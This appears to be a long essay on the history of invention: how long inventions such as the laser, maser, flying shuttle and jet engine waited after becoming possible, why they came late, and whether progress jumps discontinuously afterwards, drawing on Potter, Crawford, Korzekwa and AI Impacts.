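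A language model's opinion of a lathe's accuracy, based on a drawing, is weak evidence. A bigger problem is that the question already includes the principle that a needle shaken by sound can cut a groove, which can then shake another needle. In 1857 Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville patented a device that traced sound waves on a sooty surface but couldn't play them back. Counting from that patent, the wait for the phonograph was twenty years. Charles Cros, a French poet and inventor, worked out how to play back such traces in 1877, independently of Edison. As with photography, such close timing suggests that the invention had recently become easier.

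Potter's question has a milder form of the same problem. When we ask how soon a team could have built a stethoscope, we have already told it what to build. René Laennec, who invented the instrument in 1816, started with a rolled-up sheaf of paper, which a doctor in 1600 could have made just as well. But the sounds were useful mainly because Laennec could compare them with what he found in the bodies of patients who had died, and that kind of systematic comparison was fairly recent. A working stethoscope could have been built centuries earlier, but it would not have been very useful until much closer to 1816.

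Reinforced concrete raises a similar question. The Romans had both concrete and iron, so one can argue for a wait of nearly two thousand years. But modern builders used Portland cement, which Joseph Aspdin patented in 1824, and counting from that date gives a wait of only a few decades. The choice between these dates depends on whether Roman concrete grips an iron bar well enough and protects it from rust, and whether any Roman builder could have afforded the iron. Crawford's rule is slow to apply because almost every invention raises questions of this kind. A language model can answer 190 of them in an afternoon, but its answers may not settle them.

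The study is still useful. Errors in individual dates may partly cancel out, and Potter has published his prompt and all the answers, so anyone can dispute a particular answer. The finding that most important inventions since 1800 came within a few decades of becoming possible would probably hold even after many corrections. The eight waits of more than a millennium are much less secure, because correcting for a single overlooked part can eliminate any of them.

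### Have waits become shorter?

Potter found that inventions made after 1900 generally came sooner after they became possible than earlier ones did. The obvious explanation, and a plausible one, is that people have become better at spotting and using opportunities. Crawford treats invention as a matter of chance, with odds that improve as the need becomes more pressing and as more people have the education, money and time to work on it. He therefore expects longer delays in poorer and less populous societies.

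*Inventing modern invention* (2024) links American patents to census records and surveys of industrial research laboratories. It finds a steep rise during the 1920s in inventions that combine technologies in radically new ways. If organised research made people quicker to combine technologies they already had, this rise also suggests that waits fell.

But waits can also get shorter when nobody has improved at all. The following calculation is only an illustration and uses none of Potter's data. Suppose the number of new opportunities per year grows at a rate *g*, while the invention rate λ is constant and the same for all of them. Inventions made in year *t* after a wait of *w* years come from opportunities that opened in year *t* − *w*. The number that opened then is proportional to e^(*g*(*t* − *w*)), and the share of them that people take up after exactly *w* years is proportional to e^(−λ*w*).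 Multiplying the two, and dropping the part that doesn't depend on *w*, gives

number of inventions with wait *w* ∝ e^(−(λ + *g*)*w*)

The average of that distribution is 1/(λ + *g*). Here is what it gives when the invention rate stays at 2%:

| Growth of new opportunities | Average wait among the year's inventions | Share that waited over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 48 years | 12% |
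| 3% a year | 20 years | Under 1% |

In both rows, a new opportunity waits fifty years on average before anyone uses it. The inventions in the second row seem to be made sooner after becoming possible because, when opportunities multiply quickly, most of the unused ones at any moment are recent. A historian who looked only at dates of invention would think that people had become more than twice as quick to use new opportunities, and would find that very long waits had almost disappeared.

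This effect could account for much of what Potter found, since science and industry clearly opened new possibilities faster in 1950 than in 1820. His list also limits how long the later inventions can have waited. Because it stops in 1970, any invention on it that depends on the vacuum tube amplifier waited at most 63 years, and many twentieth-century inventions depend on components of about that age.

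The frequency with which rivals reach the same invention can help separate the two explanations. If people had become much quicker to take up each opportunity, independent inventors should arrive at the same invention more often. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Potter found that 105 of the 190 inventions had several people working on them or at least describing a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 of those cases, more than one person succeeded or came close. The share of inventions with rival efforts barely changed between 1800 and 1970, and the share with rival successes may have dropped a little in the twentieth century.

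That counts somewhat against a large rise in the invention rate, but not very heavily, because there are only about eleven inventions per decade and it is often unclear who knew of whose work. Thomas Hancock, for instance, began developing his process for vulcanising rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. News also travels faster than it used to, so someone who hears that a rival has succeeded may give up before leaving any record of trying. A real improvement and a growing supply of opportunities could easily both have contributed, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each did.

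### The inventions that are missing

A list of inventions leaves out those nobody has made yet, so an average wait calculated from it can be too short. Suppose a hundred inventions became possible in 1900 and each had a 1% chance per year of being made. By 1970 people would have made about fifty of them, after an average wait of 31 years. The average for all hundred, once people eventually made the rest, would be a century, about three times as long.

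This bias is worst for opportunities that opened shortly before the list ends. It is also the hardest to correct, because dating the known inventions more carefully won't reveal the missing ones. The only remedy is to keep extending the list, and it is a partial one. Each time someone makes an invention that was possible long before 1970, the extended list gains a long wait that Potter's list missed.

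The starting date also excludes long waits from the list. The flying shuttle of 1733 and Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 are too early to be included, and Crawford finds them more surprising than the bicycle or the wheeled suitcase because anyone in a major industry could have seen their value. The stirrup is earlier still. Crawford's own list, which he thinks needs a more thorough analysis, has it arriving some 4,300 years after people domesticated horses.

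Potter suspects that important problems attract more inventors, which would leave fewer working on less important inventions. Some of his cases support this. People in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently. The reaper's delay therefore can't be explained by nobody having tried, which is the reason usually given in the strong version of the claim.

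Lesser inventions probably get much less attention. Potter cites Matt Clancy, who reviewed the research on independent discovery and tentatively estimated a chance of about 8% that someone reinvents a given invention within ten years. If we treat that as an invention rate, it is roughly 0.8% a year, and the average opportunity would wait about 120 years. Another study in Clancy's review, based on legal disputes over who invented something first, suggested a rate of only 0.02% a year, or an average wait of 5,000 years.

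Both figures are too low to use directly, because people seldom reinvent something they can already buy or read about, and few duplicate inventions end in a legal dispute. But both are so far below what Potter found for famous inventions that ordinary inventions may well wait longer. Potter notes that the records needed to check this mostly don't exist, because hardly anyone writes about minor inventions.

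A related worry is that some ideas look important only in hindsight, so few people search for them and everyone could easily miss them. Potter's list includes several of these, such as electrical induction, but rival inventors were still common across the whole list. He calls this weak evidence against the worry, since he did not count these ideas separately from the rest. The list also includes only ideas that somebody eventually noticed.

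### Asking a model that doesn't know the answer

Some of these problems would go away if the language model were trained only on texts from before the invention. One could train a model on texts written before 1816, describe a doctor who wants to hear a patient's heart without putting an ear to the chest, and see how often it suggests a tube. One could then repeat this with cutoffs of 1750, 1700 and so on. The earliest cutoff at which the model regularly suggests a tube would give a date by which someone who had read widely could have had the idea, without anyone having to guess what was obvious at the time.

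The method has drawbacks. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and a few of those in the training texts could reveal the answer. Models with earlier cutoff dates also have much less text to train on, so one that stops in 1700 might miss an idea only because it is a weaker model. Craftsmen wrote down little of what they knew, so a model would be better at finding a theory than a way to cast a bearing. Describing the doctor's problem to the model also supplies part of the invention, since the wish to take a picture seems to have been what was missing from photography for many years.

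Somebody would also have to build each suggested device from period materials to see whether it works. This would take a minute for a paper tube and might take a few weeks for a photograph fixed with Scheele's ammonia. The photograph test would be better evidence than any model's opinion about whether photography became possible in 1777.

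## Why inventions come late

Potter's dates suggest how long inventions waited, but not why. If something necessary was missing, nobody could do much until it arrived. A delay was inefficient only if people somewhere had the knowledge, the materials and a use for the invention, and still nobody made it. The strong version of the claim about slow invention is true only if many delays were of this kind.

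### Two gates and a rate

Crawford (2022) measures an invention's delay from the time both his conditions are met, technical possibility and a market. The first covers the science, components, materials and manufacturing techniques the invention needs. Even then, someone has to get the idea, be free to work on it, find money and help, and try things that fail. How soon this happens depends on how much research people do, how quickly they hear of one another's work, how large the reward is, and whether their society approves.

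We can write the rate as a product:

invention rate = number of searchers × attempts per searcher per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 20 people are looking for an invention, each makes one serious attempt every two years, and one attempt in 500 succeeds. The success rate is 20 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.02, or 2% a year, so the average wait is 50 years. If a necessary part is missing, the chance of success is zero and extra searchers don't help. If nobody is looking, the invention won't be made, however easy it is. In both cases the historical record shows only a long period without the invention.

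Crawford can't immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain, and even the bicycle no longer surprises him. But a low enough rate can explain a gap of any length, and the strong version of the claim is that the rate is low. To judge whether a delay was wasteful, we need to know why the rate was low.

### Missing parts and missing buyers

The turbojet is a fairly clear case of a missing component. The engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and sends the hot gas through a turbine that drives the compressor. The remaining energy pushes the aircraft. John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, well over a century before Frank Whittle, an air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930.

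A gas turbine engine does no useful work until its turbine and compressor are efficient enough. Suppose that with perfect parts the turbine would produce 200 units of work and the compressor would use 100. If both are 85% efficient, the turbine produces 170 units and the compressor uses 118, leaving 52. If both are 70% efficient, the turbine produces 140 and the compressor uses 143, so the engine can't keep itself turning. Hotter gas lets the turbine produce more work, but the blades then need an alloy that stays strong at red heat.

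In 1903 the Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling built a gas turbine that produced about 11 horsepower more than it needed to run itself. Frank Whittle's jet engine first ran in 1937, and engineers had nickel alloys that lasted well in a turbine only from about 1940, so most of the delay was hard to avoid. A few years of it were probably avoidable, because the British Air Ministry saw no use for Whittle's idea, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse rather than pay a £5 fee.

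The parts for an elevator brake were available long before anyone combined them, but there were few buyers for one. Elisha Otis, a mechanic in Yonkers, New York, put together the hoist, spring and ratchet in the early 1850s. The pull of the rope kept a spring on top of the platform bent. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and caught in teeth along the guide rails. Otis demonstrated this in 1854 by standing on a raised platform while someone cut the rope.

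Until then hoists mostly carried goods, and few buildings had more than five or six floors because nobody wanted to climb further. Under Crawford's model, the wait doesn't count as inefficient because there was no market for a passenger lift. That reasoning holds for a device nobody would have bought, but people had little use for a passenger lift partly because they had no tall buildings, which was partly because they had no safe lift. Someone who built both might have found customers earlier, so the lack of a market is weaker evidence that a delay was unavoidable than the lack of a necessary alloy.

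### Knowledge split between fields

Sometimes all the knowledge an invention requires exists, but no one person has all of it. The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, is the best-documented example.

A molecule in a low energy state can absorb radiation of the right frequency. If the molecule is already in the higher state, the same radiation can make it drop to the lower one and emit more radiation in step with the first. Einstein described this process, called stimulated emission, in 1916. At a temperature *T*, the number of molecules in the higher state divided by the number in the lower one is e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*), where Δ*E* is the energy gap and *k* is a constant. This ratio is always below one, so absorption exceeds stimulated emission and the radiation gets weaker. Amplifying the radiation requires putting more molecules in the higher state than in the lower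 one.

In 1951 the physicist Charles Townes worked out how to amplify microwaves by stimulated emission, using a beam of ammonia. He would separate the molecules in the higher energy state and send them into a metal cavity that reflected the microwaves back and forth. The device worked in 1954. Townes (1993), in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, said that none of the individual ideas was new. Engineers understood amplifiers and resonators but had never heard of stimulated emission, and the physicists who knew about it had little interest in amplifiers.

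Several physicists had come close to the idea of the laser by 1940. Richard Tolman noted in 1924 that excited molecules could reinforce a beam, but added that experimenters could neglect the effect in their usual work (quoted in Lamb, Schleich and colleagues, *Laser physics*, 1999). Rudolf Ladenburg measured a related effect in neon in the 1920s, and Valentin Fabrikant discussed the excess of excited molecules that a laser needs in a Soviet thesis of 1940.

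Far fewer people can come up with an invention when the knowledge it needs is split between fields. If 1,000 people in a technical workforce of 100,000 understand one ingredient and 1,000 understand the other, and the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated, only about ten people understand both. If the fields rarely mix, there are even fewer. The Second World War mixed physics and engineering by putting physicists to work on radar. Groups at Columbia, in Maryland and in Moscow then reached the idea of the maser at about the same time. All three worked on microwave spectroscopy, which used radar equipment to study molecules.

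The split between physicists and engineers persisted after the invention. Niels Bohr and John von Neumann both objected that Townes's oscillator could not have such a sharp frequency, because each molecule spent too little time in the cavity. Townes said an engineer would not have worried, because engineers knew that amplification with feedback sharpens a frequency. Von Neumann argued the point at a party, then came back fifteen minutes later and said Townes was right.

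Charles Townes's version of the maser may have come less than ten years after it became possible to build. It relied on radar parts and on methods of handling molecular beams, one of which he had heard about only a month before his idea. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Charles Hard Townes*, many who worked on the maser thought somebody could have invented it in the 1920s, 1930s or 1940s, but they were judging mainly by the physics.

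The laser seems to have come later than it could have. Whinnery argues in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers* that the technology of the 1930s was sufficient for some simple lasers, such as the helium-neon type, which researchers first built around 1961. This depends on details such as the mirrors, because the light gains only a few per cent on each pass and a mirror that loses more than that stops the laser. If the mirrors of the 1930s were good enough, the wait of some 25 years was inefficient, because the necessary knowledge existed but hadn't reached the people who could have used it.

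### Danger and doubt

In 1804 the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a tumour from a woman's breast while she was unconscious from a herbal drink. The drink contained two poisonous plants, thorn apple and monkshood, and he had spent about twenty years working out the mixture. According to the traditional account, his wife and mother volunteered as subjects, and his wife went blind. Doctors could not remove an overdose once a patient had swallowed it, so few of them would run such experiments and even fewer patients would agree to take part.

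Danger justifies part of the delay in general anaesthesia, but not all of it, because there was a safer method. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and the effects of its vapour wear off when the patient stops breathing it. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. By the early nineteenth century people were inhaling both at parties, and so had already taken much of the risk, yet surgeons adopted ether only after a public demonstration in Boston in 1846.

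Penicillin's development stalled for about ten years after Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. He found the active substance unstable and hard to extract, and many bacteriologists doubted that any drug could kill germs inside the body without harming the patient. Fleming did not test it on infected animals, but Howard Florey's team at Oxford did in May 1940. They gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them. By the next morning, only the treated mice were alive.

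Crawford thinks a gap of this length is normal. Difficult chemistry certainly caused some of the delay, since another British group had tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s and given up. But doubt kept the number of attempts very small. In terms of the equation, when experts wrongly put the chance of success near zero, it is rational for others not to try.

In *Development of the physics of microwaves*, Townes (2010) recalled that Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the past and present heads of his department, told him almost two years into the project that the maser would not work and that he was wasting money. He was glad to have tenure. Both men were knowledgeable physicists who worked on molecular beams and won Nobel Prizes.

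Experts don't predict much better in committees. In 1937 a panel told President Roosevelt which technologies would matter most over the next 25 years. It was right about plant breeding and synthetic rubber, but, as Townes noted, it missed antibiotics, nuclear energy, radar, rockets and jet aircraft. Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin eight years earlier, and Whittle's jet engine first ran that same year.

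These stories make experts look worse than they are, because people retell the cases where a doubter was wrong. Most projects that senior scientists dismiss probably deserve it, and dismissing them saves a good deal of effort. Doubt is wasteful when an easy test could settle the matter and nobody runs it. That describes testing penicillin in mice better than it describes the maser, which took a student and a postdoctoral researcher more than two years to build.

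### Nobody thought of it

The flying shuttle's late arrival is the hardest to excuse, because it needed no new materials or science. John Kay put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and added a string and a handle so that the weaver could jerk the shuttle across. He used it to weave wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature*, Howes quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who reckoned that millions of weavers had worked for over five thousand years without speeding up the job.

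Howes concludes that people mostly fail to innovate because it never occurs to them, and that they pick up the habit from others who have it. At a conference he attended, everyone's name tag kept flipping to its blank side, but only one person out of hundreds wrote their name on the back.

There are two reasons to hesitate before concluding that earlier weavers simply failed to think of Kay's shuttle. The first is that the shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, rivals copied it without paying, and angry weavers drove Kay to France. Howes takes this as proof that Kay had no special incentive, but it would also have given earlier weavers a reason to keep such an idea quiet. The records would look the same whether they had hidden the idea or never had it. The second reason is that one weaver used the yarn of several spinners, so faster weaving was worth less until somebody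 sped up spinning.

Still, it is hard to believe that fear or a shortage of yarn stopped every weaver in every country for thousands of years. If Howes is even roughly right, this was plainly inefficient, because millions of people could have tried, with a high chance of success, and hardly anybody seems to have done so.

### Inventions made several times

People often make the same invention at the same time, which seems to conflict with the idea that they overlook easy inventions for centuries. Kevin Kelly makes the case in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, that people take up ripe ideas quickly. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected parallel inventions and discoveries made between 1420 and 1901, and found at least six men who claimed to have invented the electric railway. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.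 The sociologist Robert Merton argued that even discoveries made by one person would soon have been made by others, if those rivals hadn't dropped their work when they heard the news.

The most persuasive example of independent discovery comes from the Second World War, when six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each found the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Secrecy kept the teams apart, so copying cannot explain the match. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 62% believed that someone else had anticipated their work at least once.

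Some of the other evidence is weaker. *Convergence* lists Niépce as an independent inventor of Daguerre's process, although the two were partners. It also cites a study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 45% of the cases, both sides could show a working model within six months of each other. But people end up in such disputes only when their dates are close, so we can't infer from the study how often close dates occur.

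A larger problem is that multiple invention shows only what happened once many people were looking. The table assumes, as before, one attempt every two years and one success in 500, and also that rivals keep working for a year before they hear that somebody has succeeded.

| Searchers | Expected successes per year | Average wait | Chance of a second inventor within a year of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
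| 20 | 0.02 | 50 years | 2% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 5 years | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 6 months | 86% |

Now suppose that only two people look for an invention in the first century after it becomes possible, and that 2,000 people look after that. The chance that nobody makes it in the first century is about 82%. Once 2,000 people are looking, someone will probably succeed within a year, and a rival will probably do so soon afterwards. A historian would see simultaneous invention, even though the invention came a century late. Crawford, writing on The Roots of Progress, likewise treats simultaneous invention as the limiting case, in which the pressure to solve a problem and the means to solve it are both high.

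The maser and the laser show how a working invention can attract competition to build the next one. Three groups had the idea of the maser, but Townes recalled "absolutely no competition" to build the first one. Visitors to his laboratory called it a cute idea and forgot about it, and several large companies were closing their microwave spectroscopy research. Once the maser had worked, companies began hiring students of microwave spectroscopy. When Townes and Arthur Schawlow then explained how to make a laser, there was strong competition to build one. Whinnery reports that in 1962 four groups announced lasers made from the same semiconductor.

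Even the statistics of multiple invention are consistent with some ideas being overlooked. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases and found that the numbers with two, three, four or more discoverers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that individual inventors are interchangeable, but a Poisson distribution also implies that some opportunities find no discoverer, and these can't appear in any list of discoveries. If opportunities in some period attract an average of one discoverer each, 37% get none, 37% get exactly one, and 26% get two or more. With an average of two, 14% still get none.

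Multiple invention is good evidence that people are not slow to solve a problem once many of them are working on it. Potter's finding that rival efforts were common among famous inventions supports this. But multiple invention is poor evidence about the flying shuttle, which apparently no one else was trying to invent.

### The right idea at the wrong time

Popular ideas can also come late because people give up on them too soon. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern looks back at a 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab, whose researchers foresaw much of the next three decades, including pocket computers and fast networks. Few of them got rich from these predictions, because they were some years off about when each technology would work.

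A failed early attempt can put people off later ones. Videophones appeared at the 1964 World's Fair in New York but did not catch on, and for decades people said this was because callers didn't want to be seen. By 2012 Gwern's aunt was making video calls on an ordinary phone. The explanation was probably wrong, and the early machines weren't good enough.

Virtual reality has a similar history. People foresaw it in the 1950s, long before computers or screens were good enough, and after repeated failures many gave up on it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, claims that somebody could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars and in 2008 for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he is right, he launched the company in 2012, so the delay was only about five years, far shorter than the flying shuttle's.

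The people who gave up had good evidence that the invention didn't work, and no easy way to tell when that evidence had gone out of date. Gwern proposes that society try ideas roughly in proportion to their chance of being the best bet, and return to old failures when the missing parts seem to have become available. Most of these attempts will fail, so few people have a good personal reason to make them. Gwern suspects that the attempts happen mainly because some inventors overrate their own chances.

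## What happens after the first working version

An invention can improve quickly even if people needed centuries to get it working. The wait may have been long because hardly anyone was trying, and a working example often attracts more people. It also gives them a crude design with plenty of obvious faults to fix. Expecting slow improvement because the invention took so long repeats the reasoning of the people who gave up on virtual reality because of its record of failure.

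Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, collects cases that bear on this. Korzekwa, a physicist who studies past technological progress, proposes four patterns:

1. The first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use.
2. Progress often speeds up after it appears.
3. Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
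4. Experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work.

### Feeble first versions

Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 by shining a flash lamp on a ruby rod with silvered surfaces. The laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. His competitors were working on designs that had clearer uses but were much harder to get right, and Korzekwa thinks this helps explain why Maiman was first. Someone who only needs a device to work once can ignore cost, convenience and reliability, and then learn from the result.

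The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1858, was slower than a ship for messages longer than about 1,400 words, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). *When Information Flows Became Fast* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, or about six words an hour. At that rate, 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days. The engineers disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables, which led to the cable's failure within weeks. The next working cable came eight years later, and most of the delay was apparently due to a lack of support.

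Korzekwa's other examples are similar. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing in Ireland, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient.

### Faster afterwards

The table gives Korzekwa's main evidence that progress speeds up.

| Measure | Before | After |
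|---|---|---|
| Peak intensity of artificial light | Doubled about every 10 years, 1800–1945 | Doubled about every 6 months for over 15 years after the laser |
| Speed across the Atlantic | Doubled in about 300 years under sail | Doubled in about 50 years under steam, then twice in under 40 years by air |
| Telecommunications capacity times distance | Doubled every 6 years | Doubled every 2 years after optical fibre |
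| Energy per kilogram of explosive | Rose 20% in the century before 1945 | Rose about a thousandfold between 1945 and 1960 |

The laser is the best example of a technology that took a long time to invent but progressed quickly afterward. The first working laser came more than forty years after Einstein described the physics behind it, but surgeons used one on an eye within 18 months, and laser rangefinders followed a few years later.

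The exact pace is uncertain. *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence might develop, gives a doubling time of four months for the first fifteen years. Korzekwa estimated the intensities for that work, but his later essay gives six months. Over fifteen years, doubling every four months gives 45 doublings, or a gain of about 35 trillion times, while doubling every six months gives 30, or a gain of about a billion times.

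AI Impacts also puts average growth from 1943 to 2008 at 190% a year, which would multiply intensity by 10³⁰. The best lasers are only about 10¹⁶ times as intense as the best source of 1943, so Grace's figure of 90% a year is much closer. By all these estimates, progress became far faster than before. The burst also seems to have faded, because the doubling time averaged about a year over the five decades after the first laser.

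Korzekwa suggests that a first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and that manufacturers get better with practice. He is less sure that this explains speed-ups lasting many decades, such as the one in steamships. The Great Western crossed the Atlantic in 15.5 days in 1838 (*Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*, The Geography of Transport Systems), and by the 1870s steamships took about six days (*Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, same source). Steam was improving much else in the economy at the same time, which may have helped.

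He names computing hardware as an obvious counter-example. Moore's law and related trends stayed remarkably smooth while engineers changed the underlying technology several times.

Drais's two-wheeler and Loud's ballpoint, both described earlier, don't fit either. Both worked, but decades passed before anyone improved them much. Fast progress seems to begin with the first version that gets many people working on the problem, which may not be the first version that works. Korzekwa picked technologies that turned out to matter, so his sample contains few devices that worked and then sat unused.

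### What comes just before

Korzekwa considers the third pattern weaker. His best example is again light, because the brightest artificial lights were already improving quickly before the laser arrived. During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project needed very bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded a high explosive with argon gas, and the shock heated the gas to about 25,000 kelvin. Earlier lamps and flashes had reached 4,000 to 5,000 kelvin.

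His example of nitrogen fertiliser is less convincing. He dates the Haber process, which makes ammonia from air, to 1920, and cites two other processes from 1910 and 1912 as the advances before it. But the first Haber factory opened in 1913, which leaves little or no gap between those advances and Haber's. Korzekwa also offers a mundane explanation for the whole pattern: nearly everything was accelerating between 1700 and 1950. Any invention from those years would then come after unusually fast progress, even if the two were unrelated.

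On the fourth pattern, he notes that some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely, and that few people in the race for the laser expected Maiman's design to work. He distinguishes this kind of doubt from ignorance. The penicillin researchers doubted the drug but agreed that the mould made something that stopped bacteria.

Korzekwa has not tested any of this statistically, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally reliable, that would mean about 84% confidence in each.

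### The bomb that worked at once

Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception to the first pattern. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. The first use in war came three weeks after the first test, so the practical version followed the invention almost immediately.

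*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) gives a physical explanation for this. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and almost nothing falls in between. A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of material, because with less, neutrons escape before they can split enough atoms to keep the chain reaction going. The first nuclear bomb was therefore unlikely to be only slightly better than TNT.

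A reader objected that small nuclear weapons exist, such as the later American Davy Crockett, which exploded with the force of ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still roughly 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

Korzekwa's explanation is that the designers needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and from extremely scarce material, so they solved the practical problems before testing anything. Without those pressures, he thinks they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. The two accounts are reasonably compatible. Physics explains why the explosion was so large, and the shortage of material helps explain why the engineers didn't begin with something too bulky to drop from an aircraft.

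Even the atomic bomb, however, was at first expensive for its explosive power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) estimates that an extra bomb of the 1945 type cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against about $10,500 for TNT itself. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the casing and other parts. A more recent American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 a ton.

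### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts wanted a way to compare jumps in things as different as bombs and bridges. It measures a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate, by how early the advance arrived. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the calculation is

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ previous gain per year − years since the last value

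AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. In its example, a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the record is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses doublings instead of units.

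A jump of ten years or more counts as substantial, and one of a hundred years or more as large. A jump is also "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lies well outside it.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how much the measured size of a jump depends on the earlier trend. In 1909 the fastest liner averaged about 26 knots. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown averaged 106 knots in a converted bomber. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. A steady earlier gain of about 0.22 knots a year would give roughly that result, because the 80-knot increase would then have taken about 360 years, and it took 10.

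Korzekwa, however, says that steamship speeds doubled in about fifty years. Going from 26 knots to 106 is two doublings, so on an exponential trend the jump is 2 × 50 − 10, or about 90 years, and the same flight is no longer a large discontinuity.

The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at about 26 knots, and aeroplanes kept getting faster before they could fly far enough to cross an ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the speed record for crossing an ocean jumped, reflecting sixteen years of gradual gains.

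Grace finds the same mechanism in the intercontinental missile, where physics sets the size of the jump. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach a high speed to travel far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the minimum speed needed to cover a distance *R* is √(*gR*), at a launch angle of 45 degrees, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is then √(*gR*/2). For 1,600 miles, that is about 7,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft to have crossed the Atlantic had managed a few hundred. Anyone watching the slower early rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

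### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends (37 in the opening of Grace's summary). Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one of these trends.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
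| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
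| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several famous inventions caused no discontinuity. The laser caused none because light sources were already improving so fast by 1960. The argon flash before it was about a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but Grace did not think that trend was clear enough to call the jump robust. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before the drug was widely used. An older drug already worked about as well, although it was much more unpleasant to take.

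Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress, and the rest came in smaller steps.

A jump often started a faster trend. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. She describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check.

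Other jumps were followed by long periods with little progress. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. After the burst of pyramid building that began with Djoser, nobody built anything more than a fifth taller than the tallest pyramid until the Eiffel Tower. These projects were big mainly because someone was willing to pay for size. Korzekwa excludes most such projects from his patterns, which cover only advances in what technology can do. That seems right, since a new method leaves more room for improvement than a very large example of an old one.

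### How common are jumps?

The 32% figure comes from cases suggested because they might have been sudden, so it is not an estimate for technology in general. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions, which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for examples. AI Impacts accepts that its cases are heavily skewed and treats its rates as roughly an upper bound.

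The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a general Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that about a third of those would survive the closer scrutiny AI Impacts applied, leaving four out of 50, or 8%.

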